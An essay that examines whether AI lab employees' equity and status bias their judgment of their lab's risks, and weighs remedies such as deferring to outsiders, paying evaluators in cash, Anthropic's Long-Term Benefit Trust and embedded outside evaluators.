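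If conviction counted as a conflict of interest, a panel on AI risk would have to exclude everyone who had thought about the subject long enough to form a view, leaving people who were disinterested mainly because they knew little about it.

The bioethicists Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth took the other side in 2018. They see no meaningful difference in principle between financial and non-financial conflicts, and few differences in practice. The two are also often linked. For instance, a scientist whose theory gains acceptance may get grants and promotions as well as admiration. The debating tournaments described earlier partly support their view, since debaters shifted their beliefs towards their own side even though no money depended on it.

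Bero and Grundy seem right about convictions, and Wiersma and her colleagues seem right about positions that depend on them. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what a person would lose by changing their mind. A retired professor who believes that AI is dangerous could decide that it isn't, with only some embarrassment. An Anthropic researcher who came to think her lab does harm might lose her job, many of her friends and her access to unreleased models.

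Professional critics would lose standing in much the same way if they changed their minds. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If he concluded that careful labs make the world safer, he would have to disown the book and disappoint the donors and colleagues who share its view. Elmore would have to leave the organisation she founded if she reached the same conclusion. Their salaries depend on donors who agree with them, so they also have some money at stake, but far less than the $44 million of an average Anthropic holding.

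Some campaigners could earn far more at a lab, which is good evidence that they are sincere but, like a founder's pledge to charity, isn't evidence of impartiality. A fair reader should discount the judgments of both campaigners and insiders because each has status at stake, and discount insiders' judgments further because they also have money at stake.

The discount can be too large in either case. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) asks whether being able to do it more safely than the competition makes it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone, and whether being paid billions changes the answer. He says he has no confident answer and is sure only that people who take on this responsibility must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. If he believed only what suited his reputation,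 he would probably have found the question easier to answer.

### Setting one interest against another

Disinterest is a matter of degree. The fifth step fails if it requires people who have no stake at all and know enough to judge a lab's whole effect on risk, because none of the candidates meets both conditions. The step is more plausible for narrower questions. A mathematician with no ties to the industry can judge whether a lab broke a public promise, and an evaluator with secure access can judge whether a model passed a test.

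People with opposing stakes may be more useful for the larger question than people with none, because they have a reason to look for what the other side leaves out. Elon Musk's lawyers read Greg Brockman's journal aloud in court because they wanted to win. In September, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether AI could kill all humans. Soares noticed that Amodei began insisting that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately, but a neutral viewer might not have bothered to check it.

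Opposing biases can also partly cancel out. Suppose an insider overstates a lab's benefit by 3 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and a critic understates it by 3, with a standard deviation of 4. If their other errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates has a mean squared error of 5, compared with 16 for an unbiased outsider with a standard deviation of 4. If the critic understated the benefit by 7 points instead, the average's mean squared error would be 9, still lower than the outsider's. It would be 14 if both judges overstated the benefit by 3 points, with the same standard deviations.

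Averaging the insider's and the critic's estimates works only if both estimates respond to the evidence. If the insider would call the lab helpful and the critic would call it harmful whatever had happened, a listener learns nothing about the lab from the average. The listener can test for this by asking each what would change their mind, and whether anything ever has.

Lab leaders and the campaigners who oppose them can also share an interest in persuading people that AI will soon be enormously powerful, because this attracts investors to the labs and supporters to the campaigns. If both sides exaggerate AI's power, their arguments with each other won't correct the mistake. Someone with a different stake has to challenge it. Gary Marcus, for example, signed the statement against Anthropic but is best known for doubting that today's kind of AI model can reach superintelligence. His reputation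 depends on that doubt, so his claims need checking too.

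## Do insiders have a duty to defer to outsiders?

The critics conclude that insiders should adopt outsiders' judgment in place of their own. Bias alone can't justify that conclusion, since a biased person who knows more may still judge better, and few well-informed people have no stake. But critics can also appeal to the old principle that nobody should judge their own case.

John Locke, in *Second Treatise*, imagined people living without a government, where everyone judges and punishes the wrongs done to them. He thought self-love would make them partial to themselves and their friends, so they needed "a known and indifferent Judge", meaning an impartial one. He thought an absolute monarch was worse than having no government, because a king who judges his own case commands a multitude and answers to nobody, while a man who judges badly in a state of nature must at least answer to everyone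 else.

James Madison (1787), in *The Federalist 10*, wrote that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". He thought groups were even less fit to judge their own cause, and that moral scruples restrain people less as more of them act together. His argument implies that employees' good opinion of their lab is no more trustworthy because thousands of them share it.

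Yet Madison thought nobody could remove the causes of faction. Instead of asking interested people to step aside, he argued that a constitution had to control faction's effects by setting many interests against one another. He also warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm", a warning that applies to anyone who trusts a lab because they trust its founders.

### When judges and directors step aside

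American federal judges must withdraw from any case in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". Nobody has to prove that they are biased, and owning a single share in one of the parties is enough to disqualify them. Company law is less strict. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a contract between a company and one of its directors is much harder to challenge if the director discloses the interest and the directors who don't share it approve the deal.

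Almost every lab employee would fail the judges' test if asked to decide whether their lab does more good than harm. The directors' test is less suited to this question. It counts directors as disinterested if they gain nothing from the particular deal, even if they own plenty of shares in the company. Those shares give them a reason to stop a colleague from overcharging the company, but they create a conflict of interest when the question is whether the company should build a dangerous model.

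Adrian Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the principle that no one should judge their own case a "half-truth" that American law often ignores, often for good reason. Members of Congress set their own pay. Many government agencies bring cases and then decide them. A federal judge rules on whether she should withdraw from a case, and if she sits on the Supreme Court, nobody can review that ruling.

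Vermeule thinks an institution may break the rule against judging one's own case when every possible judge has a stake, or when the drawbacks of using an impartial judge are too great. The people with the most at stake also have the most reason to learn the facts, so excluding them can mean excluding the experts. An insider could fairly make the same argument against excluding lab staff.

When federal judges sue over their salaries, any federal judge who hears the case stands to gain. The courts hear these cases anyway under the rule of necessity, which Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, sums up with a line from an earlier ruling: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". A lab could similarly argue that nearly everyone who understands its unreleased model owns shares in the company, so strict recusal would leave almost nobody to test it.

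But Vermeule doubts that the rule is necessary. He suggests that if a case can't go ahead without a biased judge, perhaps it shouldn't go ahead. For a lab, that would mean holding a model back until someone without shares could assess it, which would cost far less than closing the company.

His examples also come from public institutions, most of which ultimately answer to voters. Congress can set its own pay partly because the public can see the figure and vote against the members who set it, whereas most of the people a lab puts at risk cannot vote out its leaders.

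### Listening, yielding and leaving

Critics who tell insiders to defer could mean any of three duties. A duty to listen requires an insider to give outside judgment more weight than she would if she had no stake. A duty to yield requires her to let outsiders make a decision even if she thinks they are wrong. A duty to leave requires her to quit or turn down the job unless outsiders approve of the work.

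Listening to outsiders concerns what an insider believes, while yielding to them or leaving concerns what she does. A judge who withdraws from a case may still be certain which side should win. An insider can likewise obey an outside decision and keep her own opinion. She has good reason to keep it, because if she simply adopts the outsiders' estimate and they then treat her agreement as confirmation, they count their own opinion twice and lose whatever she knew.

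How strong each duty is depends on the job:

| Insider | Listen | Yield | Leave without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior safety researcher | Strong | Rarely arises | Weak |
| Head of risk evaluation, who can delay a release | Strong | Strong when outsiders want more caution than she does | Weak while she can still use her power |
| Chief executive | Strong | Strongest | A poor substitute for yielding |

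The junior researcher has a stake like everyone else's, so she should listen to outsiders. But she decides little beyond her own experiments, so there is almost nothing on which she could defer to them. She also doesn't seem to need their permission to stay. Carlsmith wrote that his decision to join Anthropic didn't depend entirely on whether the company does more good than harm. He thought that, by default, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is doing, but that one person's work can counteract it. If he is right, outsiders would have to judge her particular job to say whether she should stay, and they know even less about that job than about the lab.

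Almost anyone could use the same reasoning to excuse their work, since most people can describe their own work as the helpful part. Carlsmith says that people who use this reasoning should adjust for bias. The duty to listen applies to them too.

The head of risk evaluation has real power, and her shares and her colleagues both push her towards approving releases. If she wants to release a model and outsiders who have seen the same results want another month of testing, she has good reason to defer to them. If she wants the extra month and they don't, her judgment runs against her interest, so her shares are no reason to abandon it.

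A chief executive sets the whole company's pace and usually has the largest stake. He also chooses which outsiders the company consults, and if he can pick people who agree with him, listening to them demands little of him. Resigning might achieve nothing or do harm. One reader of Carlsmith's essay asked whether, if Dario Amodei tried to take Anthropic out of the race, investors would replace him with somebody who would maximise profits. An executive who doubts his own judgment does more good by letting outsiders block a release than by leaving the decision to a successor who holds the same shares and has fewer doubts.

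### Power over other people's risk

So far, the case for deferring has rested on accuracy. But even if lab leaders were unbiased and knew more than anyone else, there would still be the question of whether they have the authority to impose the risk from their work on everyone. Carlsmith objects to private companies doing this, and adds in a footnote that ideally no single government or international project would be in a position to do it either.

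A surgeon may be the best judge of whether an operation is worthwhile, but she still needs the patient's consent. Dario Amodei owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, while his life is one of about eight billion that a catastrophe would end. The public would also share in the benefits of AI, but it has no say in whether those benefits justify the danger.

The duty to defer therefore grows with a person's power over the risk. A junior researcher has very little such duty, because running an experiment exposes other people to little risk. The duty applies fully to a chief executive, whose position is somewhat like that of Locke's monarch, although he has to contend with laws and competitors.

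Which outsiders insiders should defer to also depends on whether the reason for deferring is accuracy or authority. Someone who wants the most accurate answer should consult experts, but experts have no more right than the company to accept a risk on other people's behalf. Only a government, or some other body that answers to the public, could have that right, and it might choose badly.

A lab can reply, as labs usually do, that rivals will carry on regardless, and Carlsmith doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone. That argument may justify staying in the race, but it is a much weaker reason for a lab to make every decision itself, since it could keep building models and still let outsiders forbid particular releases.

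### A reason to yield that doesn't depend on bias

Suppose that each of five labs could release a new kind of AI model, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. The labs care only about the common good, and each makes an honest estimate with random errors. If the true net harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, each lab has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release would help. The model will be released if at least one lab makes that mistake, and the chance of that is 58%.

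Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The most optimistic member decides for the group, so the group acts too often even though nobody in it is biased. If the five labs in the example followed a majority vote, the chance of a harmful release would drop from 58% to about 3%.

A lab that can't consult the others can set itself a stricter standard for acting. In one version of the model, each of four agents who can act alone should do so only if it estimates the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero. A lab can also accept a group decision without agreeing with it, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

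A vote among the frontier labs would be flawed, though, because it would leave out everyone who decided against starting a lab. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the power to act only because they thought the project was a bad idea and never developed the means. They also raise the possibility of giving a vote to everyone affected, but don't settle the question.

In the model, an action has the same value whoever takes it, but Anthropic's main defence is that it matters a great deal who builds the technology. The curse therefore has little bearing on whether a careful company should join a race that others have already started. It applies better to a step nobody has yet taken, such as releasing the first model with some dangerous ability.

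The curse also applies when any one person can block something good. If each of five managers could veto a release that would do as much good as the earlier one did harm, there would be a 58% chance of at least one mistaken veto. So the head of risk evaluation has some reason to consult others before she delays a release, even though her shares don't push her to delay. She has less reason to worry than someone about to approve a release, because she can lift a delay next month but may not be able to undo a release. A joint pause has the same problem, since a single lab can undermine it by refusing to join.

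Whistleblowers are a difficulty for this argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of America's war in Vietnam, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, defends acting alone more generally. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may support acting alone, though people may just remember the successes better. They suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included outsiders. An employee who wants to warn the public about her lab could do the same, and shouldn't treat her colleagues' disapproval as decisive.

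### Outsiders who disagree, or who risk nothing

Insiders can object that outsiders disagree with one another. Suppose ten informed outsiders each have an independent 50% chance of approving of a lab's work. The chance that at least one approves is 99.9%, and the chance that all ten do is 0.1%. A duty to leave unless "outsiders approve" would therefore almost never require insiders to leave if one approval were enough, and almost always require it if all ten had to approve. The duty has to specify who the outsiders are and how many must agree.

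Disagreement among outsiders weakens the other duties less. An insider who is 90% sure that her lab reduces risk should become less sure when she learns that well-informed people without shares are evenly split. People can also yield to a divided body if they have agreed on a procedure in advance, as litigants do when a court rules against them five to four.

Another complaint is that outsiders lose nothing when their advice is bad. A professor who persuades a careful lab to stop loses no money if a reckless rival takes its place. But judges lose no money over wrong verdicts either, and recusal rules exist to keep them from having a financial stake in their cases. Advisers need a reason to be careful that doesn't favour one answer over another. The Gujarat trial gave auditors such a reason by paying them more for accurate readings. That wouldn't work for judgments about a lab's total effect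 on risk, but advisers can publish narrower predictions under their own names and let others check how accurate they were.

### Moral questions and personal choices

Whether to work at a lab is partly a moral question, and many philosophers find it odd to settle moral questions on another person's word. Alison Hills made a well-known case against doing so in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) restates her argument that a good person should understand why an act is right or wrong, which includes being able to explain the reasons and apply them to similar cases. Simply being told that an act is right or wrong doesn't provide that understanding. An engineer who quits only because a respected critic told her to may do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

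Hills nevertheless accepts that some adults should defer because their own judgment is too biased or flawed. She cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. Jones thinks Peter should have believed the women he knew when they told him that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why. An insider with $10 million in shares may be similarly bad at spotting problems at her lab.

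But Peter had an obvious group of people to trust. Hills also reports Paulina Sliwa's argument that nobody can expect to find a reliable person to defer to on a disputed question, although Sliwa generally defends moral testimony. The morality of working at an AI lab is highly disputed, so her argument would apply to it.

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a better judge is sometimes morally required. His argument supports deferring to a trustworthy decision-maker, but it doesn't help an insider identify one.

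Much of the disagreement about labs is also factual, and Hills does not object to taking someone's word on factual questions, such as whether rivals copy a lab's precaution. She also allows for moral advice that comes with reasons, since weighing those reasons exercises moral understanding. Her argument is against adopting a moral belief solely on someone else's word, and it does not undermine the duty to listen to outsiders.

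A related objection is that a career is too personal a choice to hand over to outsiders, who don't know whether an engineer gets on with her team, what else she could do or who depends on her salary. That is a good reason not to let a panel decide where she works. But it doesn't give her a right to decide alone what the company releases, just as choosing her own career doesn't free a pilot from having to obey air traffic control.

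### If worried people stay away

The replacement objection is that if everyone who fears AI refuses to work at the labs, people who don't fear it will take the jobs. Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety staff help labs look responsible and recruit idealistic engineers. One commenter answered that the labs would look almost as responsible without them, because someone less skilled and less worried would take each job.

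The commenter added that beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, so removing the people who give warnings changes what everyone else thinks. The commenter even favoured worried people taking ordinary engineering jobs, because colleagues can easily dismiss a safety researcher's alarm as part of the job. An 80,000 Hours staff member also disagreed with Ellen, and said that for some readers a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best step.

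Ellen replied that people should think about the decision as a community. He argued that if well-known organisations stopped recommending lab jobs, many more people would realise that the work might need restricting. He said he would rather see less talented people join.

These arguments are about different questions. Suppose a worried head of risk evaluation would delay six of the next ten dangerous releases, and her likely replacement would delay three. If she alone resigns, three more dangerous releases go ahead without delay. A refusal by hundreds of people might slow the company or change public opinion, but she can't bring that about by herself. It's also unclear that it would work, since even Holly Elmore expected a mass walkout by safety staff to change almost nothing at the labs.

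The replacement objection also holds only if the lab can find someone just as good at advancing the company's work and worse at restraining it. That seems likely for most engineers and less likely for rare specialists, whose departure might slow the company down. An insider has an obvious interest in believing that her replacement would be worse, so she should ask someone else to check that guess.

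In any case, the objection is only an argument against leaving. An insider who stays can still listen and defer to outsiders, and she has more reason to do so if she justifies keeping the job by saying that she would heed warnings her replacement would ignore. She loses that justification if she ignores the warnings herself.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

Insiders can also commit themselves before the pressure builds. Carlsmith partly did this in his essay. He said he would see it as a strong reason to go if Anthropic left him unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted. More generally, if he concluded that the job was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave. But he didn't say what would show that it was a mistake, or ask anyone else to judge.

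A reader of Elmore's post suggested that lab employees publicly set yellow lines, at which they would seriously reconsider, and red lines, at which they would quit. The best time to write the lines down is before accepting the job, or at least before much equity has vested. The bargaining experiments suggest that people judge more fairly before they know which side they are on.

The conditions should come from the person's own reasons for joining. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make an atomic bomb, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build one and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. An insider who works at a lab because its rivals are more reckless could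 likewise write down what evidence would show that they aren't. If she is relying on rivals to copy her lab's precautions, she could name a precaution and the date by which she expects them to adopt it.

She should also name the people who will judge whether the conditions have been met, since otherwise she would again be judging her own case. Two critics would be better than one, perhaps someone who wants the lab closed and someone who merely distrusts it. They would decide only whether something she described in advance has happened, not whether the lab makes the world safer.

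An employee might have written in 2023 that she would leave if Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other labs did not. In February 2026 she would have heard the company's case for dropping the promise, and might well have been convinced. Her critics could then have asked what had changed since she wrote the condition. If she had a good answer, she could have published it and stayed.

Confidentiality will sometimes prevent an employee from showing a critic the evidence needed to judge her case. Conditions that depend on public facts avoid this problem. For other conditions, she could treat her employer's refusal to let any outsider see the evidence as a yellow line in itself.

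A chief executive can do more by stopping a release than by resigning, so it is better for him to promise to stop than to promise to leave. He could publish in advance which test results would make him stop, and name outsiders who will say publicly whether the company has reached them. The outsiders couldn't force him to keep his word, but he would find it harder to change the rules quietly once following them became expensive.

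## Can pay and oversight be arranged so that less rests on insiders' judgment?

Promises like these still depend on the people who make them. A company can also change what its staff stand to gain from a decision, or give part of the decision to someone else.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed that AI companies stop giving equity to the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, and pay them in cash instead. Nearly everyone at the labs, including these people, received much of their pay in equity. Those shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so anyone whose job was to warn of danger could lose a fortune by doing it.

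Cost is not much of an obstacle. One participant in the online discussion of his proposal put a mid-level engineer's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing $600,000 of equity with cash for each of 100 risk evaluators would cost $60 million a year. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale. One year of that cash for the evaluators would be about 0.05% of the $117 billion.

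Deciding who counts as a risk evaluator is harder. The people who run the tests do, but executives decide how to act on the results, and they own far more shares. If a company withheld equity only from its testers, those executives would still make the decisions. One participant wanted all technical and policy staff to go without equity, so that more people would consider the problem without that incentive.

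Another objection was that owning shares makes a warning more convincing. An evaluator who calls for a delay that will cost her as much as anyone shows that she means it, and her colleagues may listen because they see her as one of them. Someone answered that a company should act on its estimate of the risk, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems or what the warning cost her. It should, but colleagues' goodwill probably does matter at a real company. The participant who raised the objection still favoured paying evaluators in cash. Fewer people will give a warning that costs them millions, even though such a warning may be persuasive.

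Paying insiders in cash instead of shares weakens the critics' first premise, that insiders have large stakes, but only for the people paid this way and only for their future pay. They would keep the shares they already own unless they sold them. They would still have their colleagues, their standing and a salary they could lose.

The employee in the earlier example stood to lose $400,000 if a delay knocked 10% off the share price. If she held no shares, that fall would cost her nothing. But if arguing for the delay made her ten percentage points more likely to lose her job, and her next job paid $300,000 a year less for three years, her expected loss would still be $90,000. American federal judges don't have this problem, because Congress can't cut their salaries and they can serve for life. A lab could copy part of that protection by giving an evaluator a fixed-term contract that pays out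 in full if the lab dismisses her early.

### Why Joe Carlsmith accepted equity

Scholl put the question to Joe Carlsmith in November 2025, when Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic. Scholl thought anyone taking such a job should first make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums if they came to think further training or release was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He thought equity could bias his view of the risks and, even if he saw them clearly, give him a selfish reason to prefer something worse for the world. He accepted that refusing equity would remove much of both problems, but noted that a cash salary can also bias people, since they may not want to risk it by annoying their employer.

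But the sum was large enough that he didn't want to turn it down casually. He could give some of it away, and he thought many people who share his concerns should be glad that some Anthropic staff had kept their equity, depending on how much they donate and to whom. He was also open about his other reasons, including security, the freedom to pay for his own projects, helping his family and perhaps having children.

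He also worried that if safety staff came under pressure to refuse equity and got nothing in return, safety jobs would pay much less than other research jobs, and strong researchers who care about money would avoid them. That is a good argument against expecting volunteers to take a pay cut, but it doesn't count against Scholl's proposal if the company makes up the difference in cash.

Carlsmith's plan was to accept the equity for now, talk it over with colleagues and friends, and perhaps sell it or give it up later. But he may already be biased when he makes that decision. By then he will have spent longer among colleagues who own shares, and if the price has risen, giving his up will cost more. He noted that he had a conflict even before anything vested, because he would get the shares if he stayed long enough. He could reduce the problem by choosing a date and asking a friend outside the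 industry to make the decision.

Other participants disagreed about what a refusal would signal. One thought the signal mattered more for Carlsmith than for an ordinary employee, because he was more likely to end up in a position where the public needed to trust him. Another thought outsiders would more readily believe someone with no shares, but that holding shares might help inside the company, because a shareholder could tell colleagues that a costly decision would hurt everyone equally. Carlsmith said he cared more about whether he was biased than about how it looked.

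Someone else doubted that a person whom equity could sway was right for the job. One reply was that people can measure so little about AI risk that it will rarely be obvious in any particular case that survival is at stake. Honourable people can talk themselves into a great deal when the evidence is that unclear, so hiring them isn't enough.

### Shares promised to charity

Many insiders have pledged part of their equity instead of refusing it. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80%, and the company also adds to its employees' gifts. One employee, who had made a legally binding pledge of half their shares, wrote online that the company gives three dollars for every dollar pledged by relatively early staff, on up to half of their equity. For later staff, it gives one dollar for every dollar pledged, on up to a quarter.

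A pledge reduces what the employee personally has at stake, but a match can increase the total. Suppose an early employee holds $10 million in shares, the company pays its match in shares, and the price falls by 10%:

| What she does with her shares | Her own loss | Her charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | $1 million | None |
| Pledges half, with no match | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Pledges half, with a three-to-one match | $500,000 | $2 million |
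| Sells them all and buys unrelated investments | None | None |

If she cares only about her own money, the pledge halves her reason to want a high share price. If she cares about her charities as much as about herself, the matched pledge raises the amount at stake from $1 million to $2.5 million. The most altruistic employees may therefore have the strongest financial reason to think well of the company. The charities could remove this incentive by selling the shares as soon as they received them, but restrictions on sales after the listing would delay that.

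The company has also set up its own charity, the Public Benefit Fund, and put 846.8 million shares into it, about 5% of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Pledges and funds like this weaken the suspicion that insiders are simply greedy. But they leave most of the first premise in place, and they make the critics' fifth step harder, because groups that hope for a grant are no longer disinterested.

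### The stock-to-zero question

Anthropic also tries to choose people who care less about money. Every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero.

It's unclear how many candidates hear that version. A former employee said the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them, and some applicants remembered only a general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Two former employees said the process didn't include the question in the past. Posts on Blind, a site where workers write anonymously, indicate that candidates were being asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that the company has held a culture interview "since day one", but that doesn't show when this question was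 added.

A candidate can easily guess what the interviewer hopes to hear. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". If the company turns down people who say this, it will reject some frank candidates along with some greedy ones, and hire some who gave the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

The question also describes a decision the company has already made. An employee who would accept the loss of her shares might still never argue for such a decision, because by then her shares and colleagues would have affected her view of whether it was necessary. So even a perfect version of the question would only keep out people who openly put money first. It wouldn't address the second premise, that stakes distort honest people's judgment, and it might strengthen the selection effect by filling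 the company with people who already believe in its mission.

### Trustees without shares

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most ambitious attempt by any lab to give power to people with no financial stake. The trust has five seats, and its main power is to choose most of the company's directors. Trustees own no equity in the company and are paid only for their time and service, Anthropic said when Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in June 2026.

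The October 2026 prospectus sets out how this works. Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from profits:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |
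| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, one of them subject to an extra approval requirement, and the general vote elects the other three. The founders' single share alone decides that vote, so ordinary investors can't elect any director against the founders' wishes.

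The founders together own about 10% of the company and cast just over half of the general vote. They will keep that voting power even after they give away 80% of their shares. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, Lichtenberg reports, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders lose their special voting power once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

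This arrangement protects the company from outside investors who might punish a costly safety decision, but the founders' own interests can still bias their judgment.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They work mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. A director without shares would be better placed than a founder to approve an expensive delay. But the rule against owning equity covers the trustees, not the directors. Companies often pay directors in shares, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out in explaining how normal boards come to favour investors.

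The trust does have a say in one important decision. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another officer usually decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that the board and the trust must both approve any case for going ahead that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger.

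That argument leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning, so requiring approval from people without shares is sensible. But the exception applies only when someone decides that the case relies "heavily" on the argument, and Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets the approvals before it proceeds.

### Who can overrule the trust

Critics doubted the trust's power long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Anthropic hadn't published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

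Anthropic had already acknowledged part of this. Its explanation of the trust describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it if it went wrong. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which examined the company's charter shortly before the listing, found nothing there that let shareholders override the trust. It infers that the power must lie in the trust's own agreement. Anthropic published that agreement with its prospectus.

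The listing changed who could use such a power. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders will mostly run the company for as long as their special share lasts, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares are meant for such votes. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

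Needing the employees' support makes it harder for the founders to remove a check on themselves. But employees have much the same interests as the founders in a dispute over whether to stop building models. They would be voting on whether to overrule the only people in the structure who own no part of the company. Their vote would be a better safeguard against a plan by the founders that would harm staff as well as the public.

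A structure that nobody could override would have problems too. Four or five trustees, whom no voter chose, would have permanent control over a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Existing trustees choose new ones for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, Zinner reports. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which is allowed because Nasdaq's rules don't require a company under this kind of control to keep it independent, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The notice gives an insider with a very large stake a chance to comment on who will oversee her company, though it gives her no veto.

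Outsiders would also struggle to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma explains that shareholders who want to do so in court must together hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. At the offer price, a stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company, but its Class N shares have no general vote, so presumably even it wouldn't qualify. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the agreement, but members of the public can't, although the trust exists for their benefit.

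The trustees may also lack some knowledge they need. The first five included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. By October 2026 the four trustees had backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can tell whether a chief executive is being evasive, but they may have to rely on the company's own staff to judge whether a safety argument is sound.

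They have also been slow to use their power. One of the trust's board seats became vacant in May 2026, and loops found it still empty in early October. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it hadn't, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

The trust is meant to address the last two steps of the critics' argument by finding disinterested people and letting them make some decisions. It doesn't address the first four, since insiders keep their shares and any biases that come with them. This approach works better for choosing directors than for judging whether the company should exist, and it works only while the founders and employees allow the arrangement.

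### Money for a pause

Directors with no personal stake may still approve a risky release if a delay would ruin the company. Sharma suggests that before each launch, boards ask the finance chief what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customers and pay. A board that has budgeted for a delay faces less pressure when its safety staff ask for one.

Anthropic could afford to delay a model for 90 days. About $70.7 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the year from the end of September 2026, according to Zinner. Spread evenly, that is about $17 billion every 90 days. The company could pay this from the $117 billion it raised even if it lost all its revenue for the period, which delaying one model wouldn't cause. A pause would still hurt the share price, so the cash does more to protect the company than to change what its staff have at stake. But it does make it harder for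 leaders to argue that the company can't survive a pause.

### OpenAI's foundation

At OpenAI too, a nonprofit foundation controls the business on paper. But nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, and Sam Altman chose the current board, according to Fortune (2026). The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that these directors are no more constrained than the ones who dismissed Altman in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do anything reckless soon, but he worries that the arrangement has to work for decades, under successors who may be less agreeable.

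If the OpenAI foundation is meant to check the company's judgment, its overlap with the company is a weakness, because people would be reviewing their own decisions. The foundation also owns a large part of OpenAI, so even a director who owns no shares can want the share price to rise so that the foundation has more to give away. Anthropic's trust has no such holding, which makes it more disinterested.

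OpenAI's board gave in to its staff in 2023 after they threatened to leave, which is a warning for both companies. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat if the directors they had chosen stopped a major release. Even if a trust makes it easier for disinterested people to decide, thousands of employees could still leave instead of carrying out the decision.

### Outsiders with employee-like access

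Outside evaluators' biggest weakness is their lack of knowledge, and labs have begun to address it by letting them work much as staff do. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

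OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions, because readers can often see that a company has blacked out a paragraph but not which questions the assessor had no permission to ask. A delay can also do harm if it means a report on a model's dangers comes out after the model does. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor who hopes to renew the agreement may find it hard to refuse.

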